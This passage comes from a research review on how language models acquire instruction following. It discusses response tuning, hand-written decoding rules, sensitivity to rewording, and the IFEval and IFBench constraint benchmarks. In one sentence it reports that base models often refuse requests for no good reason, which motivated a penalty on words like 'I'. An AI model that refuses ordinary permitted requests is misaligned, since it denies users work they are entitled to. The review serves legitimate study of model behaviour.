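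$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction}),$$

where response′ belongs to the other instruction. Guessing would succeed half the time. The base Llama-2 succeeded 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. OLMo scored 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after.

So tuning did not make the models any better at matching responses to instructions, but it could still change their behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives a 30% probability to another request, 1% to the recipe and 0.01% to a biography of Napoleon. If response tuning makes every assistant-like response 100 times as likely relative to other text, the recipe becomes the most likely of the three, even though the training never connected it to the request. Its probability rises to about 50%, while another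 request falls to 15% and the biography reaches only 0.5%.

However, the test is easy because the subject matter alone is enough to tell a tiramisu recipe from a biography. If the instruction asked for a summary in 20 words, a 200-word summary of the right article would also beat a random response. The near-equal scores show that base models can already recognize a relevant response, but not that they can tell full compliance from partial compliance.

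### Training on a single task

The success of response tuning might mean that a model only needs to learn the general style of good responses. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training on responses that would be wrong for almost any other request. They kept the prompts this time but limited each model to one task. The table gives win rates against the same instruction-tuned opponents:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
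|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 math word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems, requested by title | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes, requested by name | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Four of the five datasets produced fairly general instruction following. A model trained only on poems could write a recipe or a biography on request. The patchwork view predicts that such a model would respond to every request with a poem, or fail. The general-disposition view explains the result better, because a model might learn to follow instructions from poetry requests. But that can't explain response tuning, where the model sees no requests. The elicitation view can explain both results.

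Chess was the exception, which shows that some kinds of fine-tuning do not bring out instruction following. The prompts contained two players' ratings and the responses listed the moves of a game. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the chess-tuned model how the US states got their names, it produced another chess game. They suspect this happened because most games start with one of a few moves, so the model may have learned to begin that way regardless of the prompt. Chess was also the only dataset whose prompts were not in ordinary language, so the experiment can't show which feature mattered.

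The narrowly tuned models also kept their narrow style on requests close to their training data. Hewitt and colleagues measured how similar each of LIMA's instructions was to the math problems, and how similar the math-tuned model's answers were to the math solutions. On requests very similar to the math problems, the model used the same notation and layout as the solutions. On most others it gave an ordinary answer, apart from leftovers such as ending with four hash signs and a number. The training therefore created something like a patch that covered only nearby requests, and elsewhere the model's behavior resembled neither the patch nor the base model. This fits well with Yan and colleagues' finding that one model can combine stored skills with a general procedure.

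A model tuned only to write code may still follow other instructions, which its developer might not expect. For safety, Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test such a model as thoroughly as a general-purpose chatbot.

### Three rules instead of training

Why would such different kinds of training have the same effect? Hewitt and colleagues proposed that only a simple change separates a base model from one that follows instructions, so many kinds of training make it by accident. To test this, they wrote the change by hand. At each step, they multiplied the base model's probability for the next token $w$, given the text so far $x$, by a probability from a small set of rules:

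$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules give each token a score $r$, which multiplies its probability relative to other tokens by $e^r$. There were three:

- **End the response.** The score of the token that ends the text rises steadily with the length of the response, at a rate of 15 points per 250 tokens.
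- **Change 15 tokens.** Words such as "I", "We" and "should" lose several points at every step, because base models often used them to refuse requests for no good reason. Symbols from the turn markers lose points too, while list marks, headings and exclamation marks gain one.
- **Avoid repetition.** Every token that has already appeared loses 1.5 points. In the published code this includes the tokens of the instruction, which also discourages the model from repeating the request.

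The rules give "I" a score of −5, which makes it about 150 times less likely relative to the rest. With all three rules, Llama-2's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, about the same as with the best single-task training. It fell to 10.4% without the rule for ending, to 14.3% without the penalty for repetition, and to 16.3% without the changes to the 15 tokens.

This is the best evidence in the paper for the elicitation view. None of the rules interprets the instruction, and the model's weights stayed the same, so any match between the request and the answer must come from the base model. But Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules by trial and error on a separate set of 56 instructions, so human judgment partly replaced training. They also considered only one of the three resulting answers they printed really good. Response tuning scored 43.3%, compared with 24.4% for the rules, so training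 may add something that simple rules can't.

### What the win rates leave out

AlpacaEval compares overall quality, so a response can win despite missing a requirement, or lose because it is dull. A win rate of 24.4% therefore doesn't mean the model followed a quarter of its instructions. The scoring method may also explain why these results look so different from those for FLAN, which did much worse on held-out tasks when Wei and colleagues trained it without instructions. They scored the model on benchmark tasks, where a fluent and relevant answer can still get no credit.

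An, Kim and Kim (2024) provide better evidence in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They developed response tuning at about the same time and tried it on four newer base models. Human raters, judging each response on its own, found 5% of the base Llama-3.1-8B's responses to 805 instructions acceptable. After training on only the responses from the Alpaca dataset, the figure was 97%, compared with 99% after training on instructions and responses together. With LIMA's much smaller dataset, the figures were 87% and 93%.

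The difference was larger on InFoBench, a test that splits each instruction into separate requirements. The response-tuned Llama met 69% of them, and the instruction-tuned one met 77%. One prompt asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. Training on instructions seems to teach a model to follow details more closely, though the model can answer sensibly without it. Tests of exact constraints therefore challenge the elicitation view more than general chat does.

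An and colleagues also mixed refusals into the responses, again without the unsafe requests that had prompted them. Gemma-2-9B then refused many more unsafe requests than before. Its refusal rate approached that of a model trained on the full pairs, and it did not refuse harmless requests substantially more often than that model. It could evidently identify which requests to refuse. The refusals helped by explaining the policy behind them, but the model still had to recognize requests that broke the policy.

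Even a model trained on 1,000 passages from news articles answered a range of instructions. GPT-4o had first cleaned up the passages and adjusted their tone, so the passages may have picked up some of an assistant's style.

### Does tuning teach more than style?

Several critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point out that tuning can greatly improve performance on difficult tasks. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared tuning on 1,000 LIMA examples with tuning on 1,000 examples of one task, either grade-school math or multi-step questions. Tuning on the task examples gave much better results on that task. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that superficial changes were enough to make a base model's responses safer and less toxic, but the model still did worse than the fully tuned model on math and truthfulness.

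These objections to the claim that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's competence have less force against the narrower claim that it supplies the ability to recognize and answer a request. The math results are also open to dispute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised the base model Olmo3-32B from below 30% to 72.2% on grade-school math with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. A program that small can't teach much math, so most of the skill must already have been in the base model. They also object that *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* counted knowledge as superficial only if a change to the model's last layer could bring it out.

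More recent work often distinguishes the form of an answer from the ability behind it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether models can keep track of objects that move around in a story. Instruction tuning improved OLMo 2 models' scores by up to 52.4 percentage points when they had to answer questions about the objects. It did not improve scores on an implicit version of the test, where the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The tuning apparently taught the models to express what they could already track.

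*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about two-stage training. With a 1-billion-parameter base model, minimal supervised tuning was enough to teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that later training mostly draws out the base model's potential, but that this is not only a matter of style. In its example, a new version of one model's later training raised the model's benchmark average from 35 to 48 with nearly the same pretraining.

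### Instructions in the pretraining text

The base models may also have had some instruction tuning already. Developers increasingly mix instruction data into pretraining, and Meta hasn't disclosed what Llama-2 trained on. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately added any such data, and its results were similar to Llama-2's. But ordinary web text also contains many questions with answers, for example on Stack Exchange. A base model could have learned from these to answer requests in general, or picked up a separate habit for each type of page. Either would fit the elicitation view.

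Models trained on old books offer a partial check, since their pretraining text should contain no chatbot transcripts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on English texts from 1700 to 1913, then tuned it on about 1,000 examples. The responses in those examples came from historical documents, but a modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the instructions. When asked about events before its cutoff, the base model gave correct information for 6.1% of them, and the tuned model for 20.5%. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model that much history, so the tuning must mostly have helped it answer with what it already knew.

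The tuned model also won 46.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model tuned on responses from modern AI. But it did significantly worse on checkable constraints than talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) first tuned talkie on requests and responses drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, then trained it further on its own responses, using Claude Sonnet to judge them. Over this second stage, the judge's average rating for instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, so the first round of tuning on historical examples had left this model a lot of room for improvement.

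## Rewording and reformatting the same request

A model may fail at a new task because the task is too hard, not because it follows instructions poorly. Researchers can largely rule out this explanation by keeping the task the same and changing only how the prompt asks for it. A model that answers a question correctly after "pick the correct option" also has the knowledge to answer it after "which of these is right?" Its accuracy should change little if instruction following is a general disposition, but drop sharply outside the trained templates if it is a patchwork of learned tasks.

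### Wordings left out of training

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, compared instructions worded as in the models' training data with new ones written by 36 graduate students in natural language processing. The students wrote 319 instructions for 75 tasks, 57 from MMLU and the rest from a reduced version of BIG-Bench. The models were two sizes of Flan-T5, a version of T0, and two sizes of Alpaca, a LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples.

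| Model | Accuracy with seen wordings | Accuracy with unseen wordings | Largest loss on one type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 54.2% | 5.5 points (two possible answers) |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4% | 59.2% | 3.4 points (question answering) |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6% | 49.8% | 11.4 points (two possible answers) |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1% | 38.5% | 15.7 points (several categories) |
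| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1% | 43.9% | 14.0 points (several categories) |

The overall drops of 2.2 to 5.6 points are smaller than a strict patchwork view would predict. But for Alpaca and T0, most of the loss came from a single type of task. The smaller Alpaca lost about half its accuracy at sorting text into several categories and only 1.4 points on tasks with two possible answers, while T0 showed the opposite pattern. If related instructions share skills, one would expect losses to affect a whole group of tasks in this way. The two models may have lost accuracy on different groups because their training data differed.

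Sun and colleagues tested Flan-T5 at sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and the gap between seen and unseen wordings did not shrink as the model grew. One flaw in the comparison is that the seen wordings were general, such as "Pick one category for the following text", while the students wrote the unseen ones for particular BIG-Bench tasks. But more specific instructions should help, if anything, so this probably doesn't explain the drop.

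Another experiment with the largest Flan-T5 is harder to reconcile with a general disposition. On seven BIG-Bench datasets, the model did better on average with an instruction it had seen in training for the wrong task than with an unseen instruction for the right one. The wrong instruction called for the same type of output, such as a choice of category. Sun and colleagues also scored the model by which of the permitted answers it rated most probable, so it could often have worked out the task from the question and the options. The familiar wording may have helped only by signaling a familiar kind of answer. Even so, a model that relied on what its instructions meant should have done worse when they were wrong.

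Sun and colleagues then tried to make the models treat equivalent wordings alike. They had GPT-4 paraphrase training instructions and minimized a combined loss,

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer and $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predicted probabilities under a paraphrase differ from those under the original wording. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. They left the model's weights alone and trained only a short string of artificial tokens placed before the instruction.

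The gains were modest. With unseen wordings on BIG-Bench, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 improved from 51.9% to 53.7% and the smaller Alpaca model from 42.9% to 46.6%. On MMLU they gained 0.4 and 2.1 points. But there was little to gain, since the original gap on BIG-Bench was only 4.2 points for Flan-T5 and 4.7 for Alpaca. The method reduced it to 2.2 and 1.3. Training the same tokens on the paraphrases without the consistency term added at most 0.3 points, so these models apparently did not learn that the wordings were equivalent just from seeing more of them.

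### Instructions with the meaning removed

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tested how much of an instruction a model needs. They removed most of the content from the task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions, keeping only the list of permitted labels for classification tasks and deleting the definition for most others. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on these reduced prompts and tested it on new tasks with prompts reduced in the same way. It scored almost as well as a model trained and tested with full definitions.

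They also trained models on worked examples whose answers were wrong but of the right type. These models did almost as well as models trained on correct examples when there were 50 or fewer training items per task, and slightly worse at 200.

Kung and Peng suggest that much of the benefit of instruction tuning could come from learning what an answer should look like. A comparison with random guessing supports this. Before tuning, only 27% of the model's answers to classification tasks were among the permitted labels. Training on one item per task raised this to 97% and raised accuracy from about 13% to 43%, close to the 42.6% that picking a permitted label at random would have scored. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so further training did teach the model something beyond the labels.

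However, these experiments always gave the model some information about the task. When Kung and Peng removed the definition, the prompt still contained two worked examples, and when they gave wrong examples, it still contained the definition. The earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues is more informative because some of its test prompts contained only a definition. There, a model trained on definitions beat one trained on short labels by almost 12 points. The two results are compatible if models use the definition when they need it and mostly ignore it when examples already reveal the task.

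Alpaca relied more on definitions. When Kung and Peng tested it without further training, removing the definitions lowered its score from 44.4 to 34.8 on tasks that required written answers, but by only 3.4 points on classification. Alpaca's training contained a much wider range of instructions, which may have taught it to rely on them more. But it also hadn't been trained on the reduced prompts. When Kung and Peng trained it on them, it lost only about 3 points on either kind of task.

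### Spaces, colons and capital letters

A layout can change without any change in wording. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a set of rules that generates plausible layouts for a prompt. The layouts differ in details such as spacing, punctuation, capital letters and whether options carry letters or numerals. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, they measured the gap between the best and the worst layout:

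$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{accuracy}(p_i) - \min_i \text{accuracy}(p_i),$$

where $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the layouts tried.

With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. On a task that asked which of four kinds of stereotype a passage concerned, removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model toward wrong categories. A wider search over 320 layouts found a median spread of 6.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a maximum of 56.

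No layout was best for every model, and a layout that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. This counts somewhat against the elicitation view. If that view is right, the best layouts should be those most familiar from pretraining, so the same layouts might be expected to work best for models pretrained on broadly similar web text.

Sclar and colleagues provide less evidence about instruction following, since most of their models were base models and every prompt contained worked examples. They varied the layout of the examples and the question but kept the instruction almost the same. But they also found large spreads in the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B-Instruct, so tuning had not removed the problem.

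### Flaw or artifact?

These results may partly reflect how researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored most of the answers twice, once by the usual automatic rules and once by asking another language model whether the answer matched the reference answer.

Scoring by shared words can make a model look sensitive to the template even when its answers mean the same thing. Suppose the reference answer is "50 years", and the model writes "50 years" with one template and "Fifty years" with another. The usual rule for this benchmark counts shared words. "Fifty years" and the reference each have two words but share only one, so this answer scores 0.5 instead of 1, though it is also correct. A judge that compares meanings would accept both answers.

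The rule for multiple-choice questions, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, can fail in a different way. Some templates tell the model to answer in a phrase such as "I have chosen option B". A model that complies will give most of its probability to the word "I", and the small probabilities left for the options may not reflect which one it would choose.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the automatic rule, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable across templates. On the mathematics benchmark, where the automatic rules already recognized equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little across templates under either method.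 Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring methods rather than the models.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) provides more evidence for this. It scored each answer option by its best paraphrase instead of one fixed phrasing, which narrowed the gaps between English and Spanish scores in open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters. Sclar and colleagues' figures also depend on the scoring method. One small layout change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when they checked whether the output began with the expected answer, but in only 11% when they ranked the options by probability. They used the first method for GPT-3.5, so its 56-point spread may be inflated.

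But the judge was told to consider only the final answer. If the prompt asked for "I have chosen option B" and the model wrote "B, because metals conduct heat", the judge would mark it correct. That makes sense in a test of science knowledge, but a test of instruction following should count it as a failure. The same distinction applies to T0's trouble with a new prompt style. Kung and Peng found that only 65% of T0's answers to classification tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions were among the permitted labels. When they forced it to choose a permitted label, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%, higher than the smaller version of Tk-Instruct they compared it with. Much of T0's poor score was therefore an artifact as a measure of classification skill, but a real failure to do as the prompt asked.

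A model's average score can also stay the same while its answers to individual questions change. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right under each of two wordings may have answered the same 80 correctly both times, or it may have missed ten of them the second time and got ten others right. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answer was either always right or always wrong. The result changed at least once on the other 27%, though the researchers present the 73% figure as reassuring.

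Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, examined this pattern in 13 models. They paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and discarded any that failed automatic checks of meaning. The models always chose their most probable output, so random sampling could not cause differences. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about 5 points. But on up to 23% of questions, the usual verdict across paraphrases differed from the verdict on the original wording, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting verdicts.

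Hua and colleagues therefore seem right that rigid scoring exaggerated the effect of templates on average performance. But wording can still make a difference to individual requests. Faghih and colleagues found that a model could often answer at least one version of a question it had failed in another form, so the failure did not always come from missing knowledge. Their questions call for facts and calculations, though, and a test of instruction following needs requests that specify what the response should be like.

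### Cousin prompts

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, ran such a test on 46 models. They took the 541 prompts of IFEval, the benchmark of constraints that code can check, and wrote nine variations on each with the help of a language model. They call the results "cousin prompts". One original asks for a blog post about sleeping well, "with at least 400 words". Its cousins are of three types:

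- **A rewording** asks for a "blog-style article" on the same subject and keeps the minimum of 400 words.
- **An added requirement** leaves the original request as it was but also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program checks only the length.
- **A changed requirement** asks for around 450 words instead of at least 400.

Their measure, reliable@k, gives credit only if the model passes every one of $k$ related prompts:

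$$\text{reliable@}k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model passes all } k \text{ prompts,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The benchmark score is the average over all groups of prompts. For example, if there are four requests with four versions each and a model passes 12 of the 16 prompts, its ordinary accuracy is 75%. If all four failures are versions of the same request, reliable@4 is also 75%, because the model passed every version of the other three. If each request has one failure, reliable@4 is 0%.

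The table's first column gives the percentage of original prompts each model passed. Each of the next three gives reliable@4 for the original and its three cousins of one type, and the last gives reliable@10.

| Model | Original only | With rewordings | With added requirements | With changed requirements | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
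| GPT-3.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

The paper's headline drop of up to 61.8% is the relative fall for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, from 58.0% to 22.2%. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as evidence that scores reflect "surface variation", but rewording accounts for only part of the drop. With rewordings alone, the same model fell to 41.4%, a relative drop of 29%, although that result covers four prompts instead of ten. GPT-5 lost 5.5 points and LLaMA-3.3-70B lost 3.2.

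The other two types of cousin change what the model must do. A 700-word post satisfies "at least 400 words" but not "around 450", so a model that meets only the first request may just be bad at controlling length. An extra requirement gives the model more to plan. Failures on these cousins show that a model that can follow one request can't necessarily follow a similar one, but they aren't evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

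Some of the fall also comes from the strictness of the measure. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. For comparison, Dong and colleagues ran the original prompts ten times with random sampling and counted how often a model passed all ten runs. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 73.0% to 53.0% on identical prompts and to 34.8% on cousin prompts. LLaMA-3.3-70B fell from 92.1% to 85.6% and 71.0%, respectively. The models chose their words differently in the two tests, so one can't simply subtract one fall from the other. Still, the smaller model was evidently unreliable even when the prompt never changed.

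Hua and colleagues' objection mostly doesn't apply here. When a program counts 380 words in a post that should have at least 400, it has not overlooked a correct answer in unusual phrasing, and the post would still be too short under a more lenient judge. Other artifacts are possible, because some of IFEval's original prompts contradicted themselves or their checking code, and a paraphrase can change a requirement by mistake. Dong and colleagues corrected the faulty prompts they found and used another model to screen the cousin prompts. GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in 78.4% of groups, so impossible prompts can affect at most about a fifth of the groups.

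A small pilot study gives a clearer example of failure without added difficulty. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 48 prompts, varying their word limits in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. The looser limit can't have made the task harder, because any response short enough for the first limit is also short enough for the second, and the model had already written such responses.

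Dong and colleagues also tested whether familiar wording makes models more likely to comply. They measured how predictable each prompt was to two Qwen models and used this to guess whether the model would comply. The guesses were no better than chance, while a probe on the models' internal activations did better. The chance-level result again counts against the elicitation view, although predictability to a tuned model is only a rough guide to what was common in pretraining.

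Qwen2.5-7B's reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to above 45% after 200 steps of training on other variations of IFEval's prompts, but fell slightly when the model was trained on the general requests in the Alpaca dataset instead. This favors either the patchwork view or the view that related instructions share skills. But the training variations came from the same original prompts as the test, and the researchers had removed only exact duplicates, so the model did not have to generalize far.

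### Models from 2026

Experiments on newer models mostly find that rewording has small average effects. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) rewrote IFEval's prompts to separate the task from its constraints, and a baseline model's average score fell only from 78.3% to 77.5%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models whether they would attend first to a living thing or an object in danger. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their choices.

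Open-ended requests can be more sensitive to wording. *AlienBench* (2026) scored models on the novelty of creatures they invented. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings that used verbs such as "imagine", "picture" and "envision". Each average came from only about ten responses, so chance may account for some of the range. A less novel creature is also not a failure to follow the instruction, because the prompt lets the model choose the creature.

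The most demanding recent test mixes rewording with other changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions in groups of four variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each. Many variants changed a name, a detail or a picture and so had a different answer. The researchers also selected questions that some model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The drop shows that the best models of late 2026 are still unreliable on easy questions, but we can't tell from these results how much of the drop comes from wording.

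### Recognizing a request and being inclined to follow it

Suppose a model does follow a request in one wording and not in another. Its chance of success with either wording is roughly the product of three probabilities,

$$P(\text{success}) = r \times d \times a,$$

where $r$ is the probability of recognizing the requirement, $d$ the probability of being inclined to meet it once recognized, and $a$ the probability of managing to. Take a model with $r = 0.99$, $d = 1$ and $a = 0.97$, which succeeds 96% of the time. If an unusual wording lowers $r$ to 0.93, it succeeds 90% of the time. If the wording instead lowers $d$ to 0.94, the result is again 90%. The score is the same whether the model missed the requirement or disregarded it, so sensitivity to wording can't refute a general disposition. That disposition could be constant and still depend on an unreliable ability to recognize what the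 prompt asks for.

Some of Dong and colleagues' results seem to fit lapses in recognition or execution better than a lack of inclination to follow instructions. Adding a general instruction to follow instructions carefully did not make the models more reliable, although a model with no such inclination might ignore that instruction too. Letting the models reason for longer usually improved reliability, and the researchers saw models use this reasoning to work out what the user wanted. Allowing several attempts and keeping one that passed the check helped a great deal. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook the much larger LLaMA-3.3-70B, so it could often write a compliant response that it had not produced the first time.

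Even if a model handles every paraphrase well, that doesn't show it has a general disposition either. It could have separate skills for word limits, forbidden words and capital letters, each responding to any clear wording of its own kind of request. Rewording tests can therefore provide evidence against only the crudest patchwork view, in which each skill is tied to a fixed template. Recent models do only modestly worse on average when requests are reworded, so that view is unlikely to be true of them.

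Results still differ greatly between kinds of constraint. Across six of the stronger models that Dong and colleagues tested, success at adding a title in a set format fell from 99.1% to 96.0% when the models had to pass all ten related prompts. For writing entirely in capital letters, it fell from 79.7% to 38.7%. Separate skills would explain this gap, but so would one disposition with very uneven ability. To help distinguish these explanations, an experiment could ask the model to state each requirement in its own words, then count a failure only if the model had stated the requirement correctly and had met it under another wording. Farajidizaji and Raina used a similar filter in their test with deliberately wrong answers.

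## Constraints the model was not trained on

Another way to tell whether a model has separate skills or one disposition with uneven ability is to train it on some kinds of constraint and test it on others. A model with a general disposition should at least attempt the new kinds, while one with separate skills should mostly ignore them.

### IFEval and IFBench

Much of this research relies on IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Its prompts contain 25 kinds of constraint on features such as length, keywords, capital letters, punctuation and layout. A short program checks each kind. For example, if the prompt forbids commas, the program passes any response without one.

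Other checks can reject a response that follows the instruction. If a response has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts this line in bold, the formatting marks make an exact comparison fail. IFEval therefore reports a strict score and a loose one. The loose score also counts a response that passes after the program removes the formatting marks, the first line or the last line. This can wrongly pass a response that is too long, because removing a line may bring it within the limit. In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts on the strict score.

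Two years later, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted that developers often generate training data for this kind of instruction following, and that the data for one model, Nemotron-4 340B, used IFEval's own constraints. They built IFBench, which has the same setup but 58 new kinds of constraint. Most of its 300 prompts combine these constraints with unpublished requests from real chatbot users, and people checked that each constraint was compatible with its request.

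One of the new constraints requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, returning to A after Z. To check it, number the letters from 0 to 25 and let $\ell_i$ be the number of the first letter of word $i$. The response passes if

$$\ell_{i+1} = (\ell_i + 1) \bmod 26 \quad \text{for every } i \text{ before the last word.}$$

One constraint in IFBench requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, so "A brown cat dozed" passes and "A brown dog slept" fails. When IFBench came out, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, although scores above 80% were common on IFEval.

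### Scores in late 2026

The strongest models have since reached scores on IFBench that were common on IFEval in 2025. In late November 2026, the *IFBench Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, listed xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The company had already dropped IFBench from its overall index in June because the test no longer separated the best models (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

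These scores don't show that models now generalize to new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues published their constraints and checking programs, so developers have been able to train on them or on similar ones. MiniMax-M3 was near the top on IFBench but scored only 44 on the overall index in June, when Claude Fable 5 led with 60. This gap suggests that something more specific than general ability, possibly targeted training, raises IFBench scores.

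The same constraints are still difficult in longer conversations. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, spread up to three of them over conversations with 4 to 10 user turns. They kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight tries. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones, so they did not seem to be forgetting them. The main difficulty was having several constraints at once.

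Most models succeeded about a third as often with three constraints as with one. A model that succeeds 41% of the time with one constraint would succeed about 14% of the time with three. If success on each constraint were independent and equally likely, that rate would be $0.41^3$, or about 7%. So success on one constraint tends to go with success on the others. A general disposition that is stronger on some prompts than on others would produce this pattern, but so would the selection of tasks, which removed the combinations that the strong model couldn't solve.

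### Training on some constraints and testing on others

Pyatkin and colleagues' training experiments are more informative than the rankings because the researchers knew which constraints the models had practiced during the experiment. They wrote 29 new kinds of constraint for training and combined them with IFEval's 25. In most experiments, they added constraints to between 60,000 and 100,000 requests and trained the models on them with RLVR.

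Their main model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had already been trained on demonstrations and on pairs of better and worse responses. RLVR raised its score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. These figures come from the paper's results tables. Its introduction gives 28.9 and 45.9 for IFBench, but in the tables, 28.9 is the score of the finished Tülu 3, a later version than the one the researchers trained, and 45.9 is the score of a Qwen model.

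A gain of 19 points on constraints outside the training set is difficult to explain if each skill covers exactly one kind of constraint. But some test constraints closely resembled training constraints. In both sets, the model must put a given keyword at a specified word position in a specified sentence. It must write one palindrome in training and ten in the test. It must also copy a passage from the prompt, located by character position in training and by word position in the test. The gain could therefore come from skills that only related constraints share.

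Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though no IFBench prompt contains more than two. The extra constraints may have taught the model to look for every requirement in a prompt, but they also gave it more practice with each kind of constraint.

The researchers then changed the numbers inside the constraints. For "at most $N$ sentences", they drew $N$ from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. Models trained on separate ranges consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's numbers did at least as well as those trained on the test's range, and often better. This could mean that the models learned particular numbers better than they learned the rule, but training on high limits may simply have taught less.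 Many ordinary answers have fewer than 30 sentences, so a model could often earn the reward for a limit of 30 while ignoring it.

In another experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues left out one category of IFEval constraints at a time. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or layout made almost no difference. One might conclude that skill with letter case and layout carries over from other constraints. The scores by category suggest a simpler explanation:

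| Category | Benchmark | Before RLVR | After RLVR on all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | IFEval | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| Letter case | IFEval | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Keywords | IFEval | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| Length | IFEval | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| Counting | IFBench | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | IFBench | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Sentences | IFBench | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| Words | IFBench | 7.0 | 48.1 |

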